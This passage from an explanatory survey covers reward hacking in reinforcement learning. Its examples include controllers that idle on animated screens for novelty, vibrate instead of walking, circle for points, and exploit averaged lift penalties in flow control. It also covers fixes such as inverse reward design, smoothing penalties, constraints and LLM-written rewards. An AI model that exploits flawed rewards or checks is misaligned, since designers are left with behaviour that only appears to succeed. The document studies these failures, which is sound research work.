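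At first this worked well, and the controller quickly left the starting room. Once outside, it got stuck in a part of the first town with animated water and flowers and characters who walked about. These combined in so many ways that the screen kept counting as new. Standing there earned novelty rewards more easily than walking to the next town.

Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Small animations no longer qualified, and the controller went on to explore the rest of the map. Whidden changed only one number, but first had to find out where and why the controller was stuck. A very high threshold would cause the opposite problem, because new places would count as familiar. Dharna and colleagues add that a controller given a list of the objects on screen, instead of the pixels, would not have got stuck this way,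 though it might have found another source of endless novelty among the objects.

### How well experts write rewards

Whidden's repair worked at once, but cases like his cannot show how often people get a reward right. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, of whom 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also cite a survey by Knox and colleagues of research on autonomous driving, in which every publication reported using trial and error. They cite the same survey for the claim that shaping rewards added in this way usually risk changing which policy is best. A car could then earn the most reward by driving in a way its designers did not intend.

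In their main experiment, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to solve a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and the aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The controller can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it must go to the water to drink. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The reward had to work whichever corners held the food and water.

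A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct and easy to write down, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added some form of shaping, and they tried about four rewards each on average.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true objective as the best policy under the simple reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In the second case, 16 of the experts (53 percent) had therefore submitted a reward that failed to specify the task.

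One participant's reward passed the easy test but not the hard one. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. A controller that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step without eating. If it leaves to eat, it earns an extra 0.5 per step at the food for about ten steps, until thirst returns. Then it must walk back hungry and thirsty, earning about 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed by the water.

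With the food 3 steps away, the controller loses under 2 points on the walk back and gains about 5 from the meal, so the trip is worthwhile. With the food 9 steps away, it loses about 5 points on the walk back, which cancels the gain, and it has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty. The best policy in that layout is to stay by the water and go hungry. These figures are rough, but they show that the same four reward values can be right in one layout and wrong in another.

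Booth and colleagues recorded and analysed the participants' remarks, which point to a common cause. In 83 percent of sessions, the participant ranked the four states by how good they seemed and gave the better ones higher numbers. But training maximises the return, so a mediocre state that lasts for 200 steps can outweigh a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up.

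Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards too closely to one learning set-up. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed the easy test, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is strict, since one better result with one algorithm counts against the participant. But a larger computer experiment also suggests that how well a reward works depends on the learning set-up. It ranked 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty by how well controllers trained on them did at the true task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

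So how well a reward works depends on the learning method as well as the environment. A designer who has fixed a reward for one algorithm may have to fix it again after changing the algorithm or one of its settings.

The study covers one toy task, and its participants had only an hour. Engineers on a real project have more time to notice mistakes, but their tasks are harder and the true objective seldom fits in one line.

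### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts write rewards that work only in some settings, a controller could allow for this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the controller should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and infer which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write that reward for the training environment.

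"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward that works well on test maps of dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it. When the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, a controller that follows the reward as written drives into it.

The method describes each path by its features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. It first works out how a robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, and records the average features of that behaviour, $\tilde\phi$. It then considers many candidate lists of true weights, $w$, and gives each the probability

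$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The exponential is large when the training behaviour scores well under the candidate weights. $\beta$ is how good the designer is believed to be at writing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the candidate before anyone has seen the written reward. The divisor $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave high scores to every kind of behaviour would wrongly look probable.

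The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ would be zero for any reward Alice might have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and the divisor. The 0 Alice wrote for lava gives no evidence about the true weight, so −20 remains as probable as it was at the start.

To choose a path, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then draw a sample of the candidate rewards and pick the path with the best worst case. Suppose each step on dirt scores −1, and the sampled weights for lava are −20, 0 and 20. A direct route with 4 steps on dirt and 2 on lava scores −44 in the worst case, and a detour of 10 steps on dirt scores −10, so the robot takes the detour. Planning with the average reward would ignore how much the candidates differ. The average lava weight is 0, so the direct route would score −4 and the robot would take it.

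The same reasoning applies to one form of reward hacking. In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, and the written reward could rely on either. The test map contained cells that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally went to these cells if they were closer. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed, because a reward based on the other sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well.

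In simulation, the cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal ones. This was true even when the robots had no feature for lava and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer first used a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. A robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold. In the worked example, the robot goes round the strange ground even though the sample includes a weight of 20, which would make that ground very valuable. The method must also solve planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments, and it fails if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. They suggest that the robot could ask the designer when the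 candidates disagree.

"Inverse Reward Design" also compares its sensor test to the racing game, in which points and winning may be correlated when the designer writes the reward but not later. CoastRunners does not fit this description well, because the lagoon was part of the game in which the controller trained, and maximising the score in that game produces circling. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training, so it would take circling as a sign of what the designer wanted. Someone therefore has to check that assumption before using the method.

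Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the approach, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts but not in others. But five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and a controller that treated those rewards as evidence of good behaviour would start from a mistake.

### Rewards written by language models

Several recent systems use a language model to rewrite the reward. In Eureka, one of the best known, the model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function as code. A training program uses that function to train a controller and returns statistics, which the model uses to revise the code. This automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, and it carries the same risk that the statistics look good while the behaviour is wrong.

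Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, illustrate the risk with a four-legged robot told to trot. It might earn a high reward for forward motion by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs instead of trotting, though they do not report seeing this happen. Their system, ROOT, adds a model that reviews videos of the trained robot and describes what looks wrong. It also keeps a record of every reward tried, so the search can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse.

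They compared ROOT with five earlier systems on seven simulated tasks, using the same language model to write the rewards in each. For the gaits, they computed an accuracy score from the simulator, independently of the written rewards. On the trot, Eureka's controller scored 79.6 percent and ROOT's 86.8. On the canter, a harder gait, Eureka's scored 0.8 percent and ROOT's 70.5. But when the task was to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk sideways like a crab, ROOT scored 48 percent, against 65 for an earlier system called Text2Reward.

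Ratings from the video-watching models are less reliable than the headline results suggest. Sadikoglu and colleagues report that ROOT raised the average rating from such a model to 4.14 out of 5, from 3.56 for the best earlier system, Language2Reward. Yet Language2Reward's trot was rated 4.61 with an accuracy of only 9.8 percent. The accuracy score multiplies several measures, including speed and smoothness, so a robot could look right and still score badly by moving at the wrong speed. Even so, a search guided by such ratings could settle on a controller that looks better than it is. Human judges preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, a modest advantage.

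A controller with a low score may have failed to learn rather than hacked its reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied these failures, mostly in grid puzzles with keys and doors. They found two common faults in rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt. In "reward flooding", the reward function gives so much intermediate reward that the controller can collect it without finishing the task. In the other, the reward function is based on a wrong interpretation of the environment's variables or actions.

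Such a reward can be worse than no shaping. In a puzzle with a gap in a wall of lava, controllers succeeded 64 percent of the time with only the plain reward for reaching the goal, and 38 percent of the time with the model's first shaped reward, although results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues then ran short training trials, checked for signs of each fault and asked the model to revise its code. One check flagged any reward on which the controller scored highly while completing the task less than a fifth of the time. Revision raised success in the lava puzzle to 54 percent, still below the plain reward. In a harder puzzle with a key and a door, controllers succeeded 98 percent of the time with the revised reward, against 2 percent with the plain reward.

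It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same warnings about common faults before its first attempt, the advantage of revising varied with the task and the model, and none of six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also produced no robust gains for simulated robots learning to run or hop. Those tasks have no clear point of success, so a check that looked for high reward with low success raised false alarms.

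Other researchers ask language models for something easier to write than a reward. According to *MimicAgent* (2026), rewards from language models are brittle and often fail to follow the instruction, especially for unusual machines such as four-legged robots on wheels. It instead has the model write code for the movement itself, as paths for the body and feet, which the controller learns to imitate. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose logical rules about how the movement should unfold over time. The method uses recorded expert movements to set the numbers in these rules and discard any rule that the experts keep breaking. This guards against some misunderstandings before training starts, though the method has so far run only in simulation.

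### Design errors or a permanent problem

Researchers draw different lessons from these failures. One is that they are ordinary design errors, which iteration can fix. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they call reward design by language models a "debugging problem", though they limit the claim to structured tasks with sparse rewards. The cases offer some support. The Pokémon controller needed one new number, and a penalty for reversing would fix the grid version of the boat race. The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study mostly made one identifiable mistake, which better teaching or a tool that computes the best policy might prevent. Programmers also ship useful software even though they expect it to contain bugs.

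The opposing view is that a repaired reward is another proxy, with loopholes of its own. Leike and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward for any reasonably complex real-world task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that every extra shaping term gives the controller something new to exploit. Dharna and colleagues reject blaming the designer, since experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most rewards. They advise distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

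The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. Proper play is enough for someone who wants a controller for one game, with one algorithm and an unchanging set of levels, but that result may not hold in new settings, as the experts' rewards for neighbouring and opposite corners show.

The published cases are poor evidence of how often a repair leads to a new exploit. Dharna and colleagues give StarCraft as an example, saying that the controllers left their battles to the game's built-in program only after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, says this behaviour appeared in the first experiments, which used no shaping rewards, so it may not have resulted from the repair.

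Iteration also depends on someone noticing the failure. Anyone who watched the boat could see that it wasn't racing, and the grid version has a separate performance score. Without such a check, a designer sees only a rising reward and can't tell whether the controller is improving or exploiting the reward. In ROOT, part of the check comes from a model that describes videos of the controllers' behaviour, and the search keeps the controllers with the most favourable descriptions. Those descriptions then become a proxy too, and the search may find behaviour that only looks right on video.

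## Simulated robots that vibrate instead of walking, and penalties on rough motion

A simulated humanoid robot can score well by vibrating across the floor instead of walking if the reward counts only forward motion. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe this as a frequent result with a standard humanoid model in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The controller makes the joints oscillate at high frequency, and the body glides forward. Ha and colleagues say that this behaviour exploits the simulator's peculiarities and that moving such a controller to a real robot is "doomed to fail".

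Walking is hard to find by trial and error, because the robot has to shift its weight, lift a foot and catch itself on every step. If each shake of the joints moves the body slightly forward, shaking earns reward almost from the start. Shaking is also easier in simulation than on a real robot, because simulated motors can deliver whatever torque (turning force) the controller commands, however abruptly it changes. Real motors respond more slowly and less accurately.

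### Why controllers go to extremes

Ha and colleagues compare the vibration to bang-bang control, in which a controller uses only the extreme settings of its motors. For example, a driver who has to cover a kilometre and stop at the end in the least time accelerates as hard as possible and then brakes as hard as possible.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when this is the best policy. Suppose an action $a$ can take any value from −1 to 1 and affects the robot's motion in proportion to its size. Let $k$ be the future reward that an extra unit of action would bring at a given moment, and let $c(a)$ be the cost of the action. By a result called Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best controller chooses the action that maximises

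$$k\,a - c(a).$$

If actions cost nothing, this is a straight line in $a$, and the highest point of a sloping line is always at one end. The best action is then 1 or −1, even if the advantage of pushing is tiny. A cost changes the answer in a way that depends on its shape:

| Cost of an action | Best action if *k* = 0.4 | Best action if *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Its absolute size | 0 | 1 |
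| Its square | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With a penalty equal to the action's absolute size, the controller can switch off but otherwise still uses the extremes. Only the squared penalty makes intermediate actions worthwhile, because the first small amount of effort adds almost no penalty and each further amount adds more.

To test how far this theory applies to trained controllers, Seyde and colleagues used four learning algorithms to train controllers that could choose only the highest or lowest value for each motor. On most of the simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking dog, these controllers did about as well as ordinary ones. The ordinary controllers also drifted to the extremes, especially on a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. In a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, the reward included a penalty on actions, so the ordinary controller used extreme actions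 for the swing but almost none for the balancing.

Bang-bang control is therefore reward hacking when the designers care about wear, heat or energy but have left these out of the reward. If they care only about speed, it may be just what they want.

Ordinary tests in simulation may not reveal the problem. Seyde and colleagues exposed both kinds of controller to sensor noise, delays and dropped signals, and both performed about equally well. They suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps in the commands, since a heavy limb cannot follow every switch. But the motors and gears still have to carry out those switches, and the simulated score does not account for the resulting wear.

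Controllers sometimes vibrate even when vibration earns them nothing. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a one-dimensional task in which the controller sees its distance from a goal and can reach the goal exactly with a single action of the right size. The trained controllers instead acted almost like a two-way switch, overshooting the goal and oscillating around it. A smoother policy would have tracked the goal better, so this was a failure of learning, not an exploit. Mysore and colleagues think the controller learns to oscillate early in training and then gets stuck in that behaviour. This vibration looks like the kind that exploits the reward, but changing the reward is the natural remedy only when the reward favours vibration.

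### A worked example of resonance

Vibration can earn especially high reward at a frequency at which the machine naturally swings, because small, well-timed pushes build up into large movements, as they do on a playground swing. Engineers call this effect resonance. The following model illustrates it but does not describe a reported case.

A 1 kg mass is attached to a spring with a stiffness of 100 N/m, and friction resists its motion with a damping of 0.5 N·s/m. The controller can push with up to 1 N in either direction. The designers want the mass to travel somewhere, but they reward its average speed regardless of direction. A steady push of 1 N shifts the mass by 1/100 = 0.01 m, where it stops and the controller receives no further reward.

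The mass naturally swings at √(100/1) = 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 swings per second. If the controller varies its push smoothly at this frequency, with an amplitude of *F* newtons, the effects of the spring and the mass's inertia cancel and only the damping limits the motion. The mass swings *F*/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2*F* metres to each side. At full strength that is 0.2 m, twenty times as far as the steady push moves it. The top speed is 2*F* metres per second and the average speed is about 1.27*F*, so the controller keeps collecting reward even though the mass makes no net progress.

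Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty of *w* times the mean squared rate of change of the push. The push $F\sin(10t)$ changes at the rate $10F\cos(10t)$, and the square of this averages 50*F*². The score becomes

$$1.27F - 50wF^2,$$

which is highest at *F* = 0.0127/*w*, or at the limit of 1 if *w* is below 0.0127. With *w* = 0.01, the penalty changes nothing and the controller still shakes the mass at full strength. With *w* = 0.1, the best amplitude falls to 0.127 and the average speed to 0.16 metres per second. No finite weight brings the vibration to zero, because halving a small push halves its reward but quarters its penalty.

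A penalty on the absolute rate of change, by contrast, averages about 6.37*F*, so both the reward and the penalty are proportional to *F*. For smooth pushes at this frequency, the vibration stays at full strength until the penalty's weight passes 0.2, and then it disappears. This threshold depends on the machine. If the damping were half as strong, the mass would move twice as fast and the threshold would be 0.4.

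It is unclear whether any trained controller has exploited a mechanical resonance in this way, and Ha and colleagues do not attribute the humanoid's gliding to one. A closer case is the simulated wing in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Closed-Loop Airfoil Flow Control* (Liu, Trujillo Corona and colleagues, 2025), where a controller blew and sucked air through a slot in the wing and was rewarded for the ratio of lift to drag. It learned to switch the jet in square waves that covered a broad range of frequencies, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this range lets the jet act on more of the flow's own structures. This was not an exploit, because the jet was meant to act on the flow. However, the reward can favour a loss of lift if drag falls by even more. The best controller raised the ratio by 36 percent but reduced lift by 13 percent, which would be a problem for an aircraft that needed the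 lift.

### Penalties in the reward

Designers of walking robots usually reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and subtract several penalties for rough or energy-intensive motion. Ha and colleagues list common penalties, including those on the joints' torque, mechanical power, speed and acceleration, and on the change in the action from one step to the next.

These quantities respond to different faults. Suppose the controller sets a motor's torque directly, between −1 and 1:

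| Penalised quantity | Holding at 1 | Switching between 1 and −1 | Rising by 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the torque | 1 | 1 | From 0 to 1 |
| Change since the last step ("action rate") | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Change in that change ("action smoothness") | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A torque penalty is the same for violent switching as for a steady hold. The action-rate penalty applies to the switching and not the hold, but it also applies to the gentle rise in action values that a robot needs whenever it speeds up. The action-smoothness penalty does not apply to that gentle rise.

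Energy penalties usually use mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. A motor holding a joint in place has zero mechanical power, although it draws current and heats up. Squared torque is a better measure of that heat. If the formula adds positive and negative power, the energy a motor absorbs while braking can also cancel the energy it puts into the joint, so shaking incurs little penalty.

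A designer can discourage gliding directly by penalising foot slip, the speed at which a foot slides while pressing on the ground. Ha and colleagues don't include foot slip in their table, but they mention two other terms for the feet. Designers often reward the time each foot spends in the air, so that the robot doesn't drag its feet, and penalise hard impacts, so that it doesn't stomp. Each of these terms is a proxy with its own loophole. Rewarding time in the air, for instance, also rewards a robot for holding up a foot that it should put down. Ha and colleagues describe balancing the penalties against the task reward as laborious.

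Seyde and colleagues tested the effect of overly strong penalties by modifying three tasks to give reward only near success and to penalise large actions. Ordinary controllers learned to do almost nothing, because smaller movements immediately reduced the penalty, and they never moved enough to discover the reward. Controllers that could choose only extreme actions solved the tasks, because they incurred the full penalty whatever they did, so it did not push them towards smaller movements.

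The penalties worked better when rewards were frequent. Seyde and colleagues penalised both the size of the actions and the change between them on the walker and the four-legged runner. The movements became smaller and smoother but only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the runner did worse on its original task. The penalty on change also required adding the previous action to the controller's state, because the penalty for the next action depended on it.

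Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier reports that when the task reward is sparse, penalising changes in the action can increase oscillation instead of reducing it.

### Smoothing the controller directly

Penalties in the reward affect the controller indirectly. The training program first has to learn how they change the return, and its estimates may be poor. Mysore and colleagues argued that smoothness doesn't need this detour, because it depends only on the controller's outputs, which the training program can compute for itself. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adjusts the controller $\pi$ to maximise

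$$J(\pi) - w_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - w_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the usual estimate of the return. The "temporal" term is the difference between the actions for two successive states, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$. The "spatial" term is the difference between the actions for $s_t$ and for $\bar s_t$, a copy of $s_t$ with a little random noise added. The spatial term discourages the controller from reacting strongly to small sensor errors. The weights $w_T$ and $w_S$ set the strength of each term.

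Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a small four-rotor drone whose controller had to match the turning speeds commanded by a pilot. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with an elaborate reward for smoothness, and with PID, a standard hand-tuned method. In real flights they measured the following:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Roughness of motor signal |
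|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

With CAPS, the drone drew 79 percent less current than with Neuroflight, whose oscillating signals could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. But CAPS followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with a 79 percent larger error, though Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight. All ten controllers they trained with CAPS could fly, while only a handful of Neuroflight's could. The comparison does not isolate the effect of CAPS's two smoothing terms, because CAPS also used a simpler reward, based on the tracking error and a minimum thrust.

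Filtering a trained controller's output, instead of changing the controller itself, can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters in their one-dimensional task. Some caused small overshoots, and one caused a complete loss of control. The controller had learned how the system responds to its commands, and filtering changed that response.

*L2C2* (2022) warns that too much CAPS-style smoothing can keep a controller from learning the best policy. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a version of CAPS that penalises changes in the action's rate of change, like the last row of the penalty table, so that the controller can still make large movements steadily.

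Ahn and colleagues compared six smoothing methods on five simulated tasks, each with two learning algorithms. CAPS gave uneven results. On a four-legged "ant" trained with the SAC algorithm, it only lowered the roughness score from 2.29 to 2.26. Their own method, CATS, reduced the score to 0.56 and raised the average return from 3,656 to 4,251. CATS produced the smoothest controller in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, on a lunar lander task, LipsNet++ was smoother but reduced the return from 221 to 135.

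CATS keeps only the temporal term and raises its weight steadily from zero during training. The controller can therefore learn the task with rough movements before the penalty smooths them. This addresses the problem Seyde and colleagues found, where a penalty present from the start discouraged exploration.

Ahn and colleagues also proved that the temporal term has part of the same effect as the spatial term. When two different states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the action in each towards the action in that next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other. The average squared difference between the actions in such pairs of states is at most twice the temporal penalty. This covers sensor noise only if similar states tend to lead to the same next states, which Ahn and colleagues assume and support with experiments.

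Researchers are still looking for a general smoothing method. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) calls general-purpose smoothing techniques "still limited". *POISE* (2026) smooths the network that estimates returns instead of the controller.

Smoothing of this kind works best against vibration that comes from poor learning, because the controller loses no reward by stopping. If the vibration earns reward, training still trades that reward off against the smoothing term. As with the mass on the spring, a small weight on that term leaves the exploit in place, while a large one also suppresses useful movement. A designer can set a firm limit on roughness instead of choosing a weight, but the limit must also be chosen.

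### Jets that reduce drag by other means

Controllers of fluid flow show how a penalty can stop one exploit and miss another. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, swirls called vortices break away from alternate sides, which increases the drag and makes the sideways force, or lift, swing back and forth. Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*, trained a controller to reduce the drag in a simulation by means of two small jets on the cylinder's sides. When one jet blows, the other sucks in the same amount. The reward was

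$$r = -\langle C_D\rangle - 0.2\,|\langle C_L\rangle|,$$

where $C_D$ and $C_L$ measure drag and lift, and the angle brackets denote an average over one cycle of vortex shedding.

Rabault and colleagues say they needed the lift term to prevent "cheating". Without it, the controller changed the flow in a way that reduced drag by up to about 18 percent but created a large sideways force, which would do damage in most practical applications. With the term, the controller calmed the vortices and reduced drag by about 8 percent.

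The weight of 0.2 doesn't rule out every such trade. The uncontrolled drag coefficient was about 3.2, so the exploit's extra 10 percent adds about 0.32 to the reward. On these figures, the penalty outweighs that gain only if the average lift coefficient exceeds 0.32/0.2 = 1.6.

They also limited how abruptly the jets could change. The controller chose a new setting only every 50 simulation steps, and at each step the jets moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards it. Before they added these measures, the controller learned nothing, because random and rapidly changing jets never produced an improvement it could build on. The smoothing was present throughout training, so the controller learned with it, whereas Mysore and colleagues' filters did harm because they changed the system after training.

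However, the lift term uses the average lift over a cycle, so a force that swings equally to both sides adds no penalty. Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found controllers that behaved much like this. They trained controllers for jets at five positions on the cylinder and at four Reynolds numbers, which measure how strongly a fluid's inertia outweighs its viscosity. Flows with higher Reynolds numbers are harder to steady. At a Reynolds number of 100, jets at every position calmed the flow and reduced drag by 8 percent.

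At a Reynolds number of 300, with the jets at 75 degrees, the reward rose and levelled off as in successful training, but the jets, drag and lift all kept oscillating. The controller reduced drag by 31 percent, more than the 28 percent that steady controllers achieved with jets at 90 and 105 degrees. Its average lift was 0.00, so a formula that averages lift over a cycle would apply no penalty, even though the lift had a standard deviation of 0.94. The average flow through the jets was also 0.00, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that there was no lift and that the jets were almost idle.

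Jia and Xu suggest that the controller may have been sacrificing steady lift for reward, and cite Rabault and colleagues' account of cheating. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the jet position differed between the cases and the controller may simply have failed to find a steady policy.

To fix the problem, Jia and Xu added a penalty on the standard deviations of drag and lift. With this change alone, the forces still oscillated in their test at a Reynolds number of 400. The flow became steady only when they also gave the controller a short history of sensor readings instead of a single snapshot. A snapshot may not show which way the flow is moving, and without that information the controller cannot time its jets to oppose the oscillations, whatever the reward. Jia and Xu did not report results for the history with the old reward, so it is unclear how much the new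 penalty contributed to the improvement.

In the same series, Jia and Xu tried to solve the problem by tuning the learning algorithm's settings without changing the reward. The reward again levelled off smoothly, but the controller had found what they call a "shortcut". It held the jets at their limits, which reduced the drag and drove the lift to its maximum. The tuned algorithm had optimised the faulty reward better, and so produced a version of the exploit that the lift penalty was meant to prevent.

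Other researchers have tried to make the result depend less on a hand-picked weight. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, base the reward on energy efficiency, using a formula with no weight to tune. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-guided reinforcement learning control of confined side-by-side cylinder wakes*, report a reward that makes training less sensitive to the penalty weight.

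### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Some penalties are needed only because the main reward is stricter than the task requires. Designers usually train walking robots to match a commanded velocity at every moment. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, point out that the easiest way for a robot to keep its body at a nearly constant velocity is to take many tiny steps. Designers then correct this side effect of the velocity reward by also rewarding the robot for the time its feet spend in the air, which makes the steps longer.

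Rudin and colleagues instead gave a four-legged robot a target between 1 and 5 metres away and 6 seconds to reach it. In the last second only, the robot earned a reward of

$$\frac{1}{1 + d^2}$$

where *d* is its distance from the target in metres. The robot could speed up, slow down or go round an obstacle on the way without losing any of this reward. It learned a new gait with longer strides, and the reward for time in the air was no longer necessary.

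In simulation, the robot also crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres with a success rate of at least 95 percent, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to match a velocity. It could reliably climb stairs with steps up to 0.40 metres high, compared with 0.22 metres for the other robot. At low speeds it used less energy, as measured by squared torque.

When Rudin and colleagues gave the same reward at every step, the robot could collect more of it by arriving as early as possible, which brought back the incentive for bang-bang control. They did not run that controller on the real robot because its aggressive movements could have damaged the hardware.

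The reward for arrival still needed penalties on joint acceleration, torque, collisions, abrupt changes in the action and acceleration of the feet. Rudin and colleagues say that these penalties no longer compete with the task, since the robot can choose the gentlest of many ways to arrive. This holds only if the robot sets off, because standing still avoids almost all the penalties, and weights that are too large could still stop it from learning to walk. To help the robot get started, they rewarded any movement towards the target early in training and dropped this reward once the task reward reached half its maximum.

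The new reward also had loopholes. If the final period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode ended before it could fall, but a real robot would have crashed. Rudin and colleagues prevented this by making the period long enough that the robot had to come to a stable stop.

Discounting caused a different problem. The robot waited as long as it could and then sprinted, because walking brings penalties and later penalties count for less. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each step on which the robot was more than half a metre from the target and moving at less than 0.1 metres per second. As worded, this rule would not penalise a robot that crept along just above that speed before sprinting, though they do not report seeing that.

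Training was also less reliable than with a velocity reward. The task reward came only at the end, and only if the robot hadn't crashed, so it was harder to predict during training, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail. Each robot also learned to walk in a single direction relative to its own body, and turned round instead of walking sideways or backwards. That direction varied from one training run to the next.

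## Robots trained under limits, and constraints in place of penalties

A penalty weight sets how much reward offsets a given amount of something the designer dislikes, such as torque or vibration. Designers often don't know the right weight, but they may know that a motor burns out above a certain torque, or that a walking robot shouldn't touch the ground with its belly. A constraint lets them specify this directly as a limit on a measured quantity. Training then searches for the highest return among controllers that stay within the limit, so in principle extra reward can't make up for breaking it.

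### A budget for cost

In a constrained decision problem, each step produces a cost as well as a reward. If $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget, the task is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Suppose a delivery robot can follow two policies. The risky one cuts through a crowded yard and earns a return of 10 at a cost of 5. The safe one goes round the yard and earns 4 at a cost of 0. The budget for expected cost is 1. If the robot takes the risky route with probability $p$, its expected return is $4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $5p$. To stay within the budget, $p$ can be at most 0.2, so the best permitted policy takes the risky route 20 percent of the time and earns 5.2 on average.

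A fixed penalty weight does not lead to this policy. The last three columns show the return minus the weighted cost:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Weight 1.0 | Weight 1.2 | Weight 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always risky | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky 20 percent of the time | 5.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Always safe | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The controller learns to always take the risky option if the penalty weight is below 1.2, and always the safe option if it is above 1.2. At exactly 1.2, every mixture of the two scores 4, so training does not favour the mixture that fits the budget.

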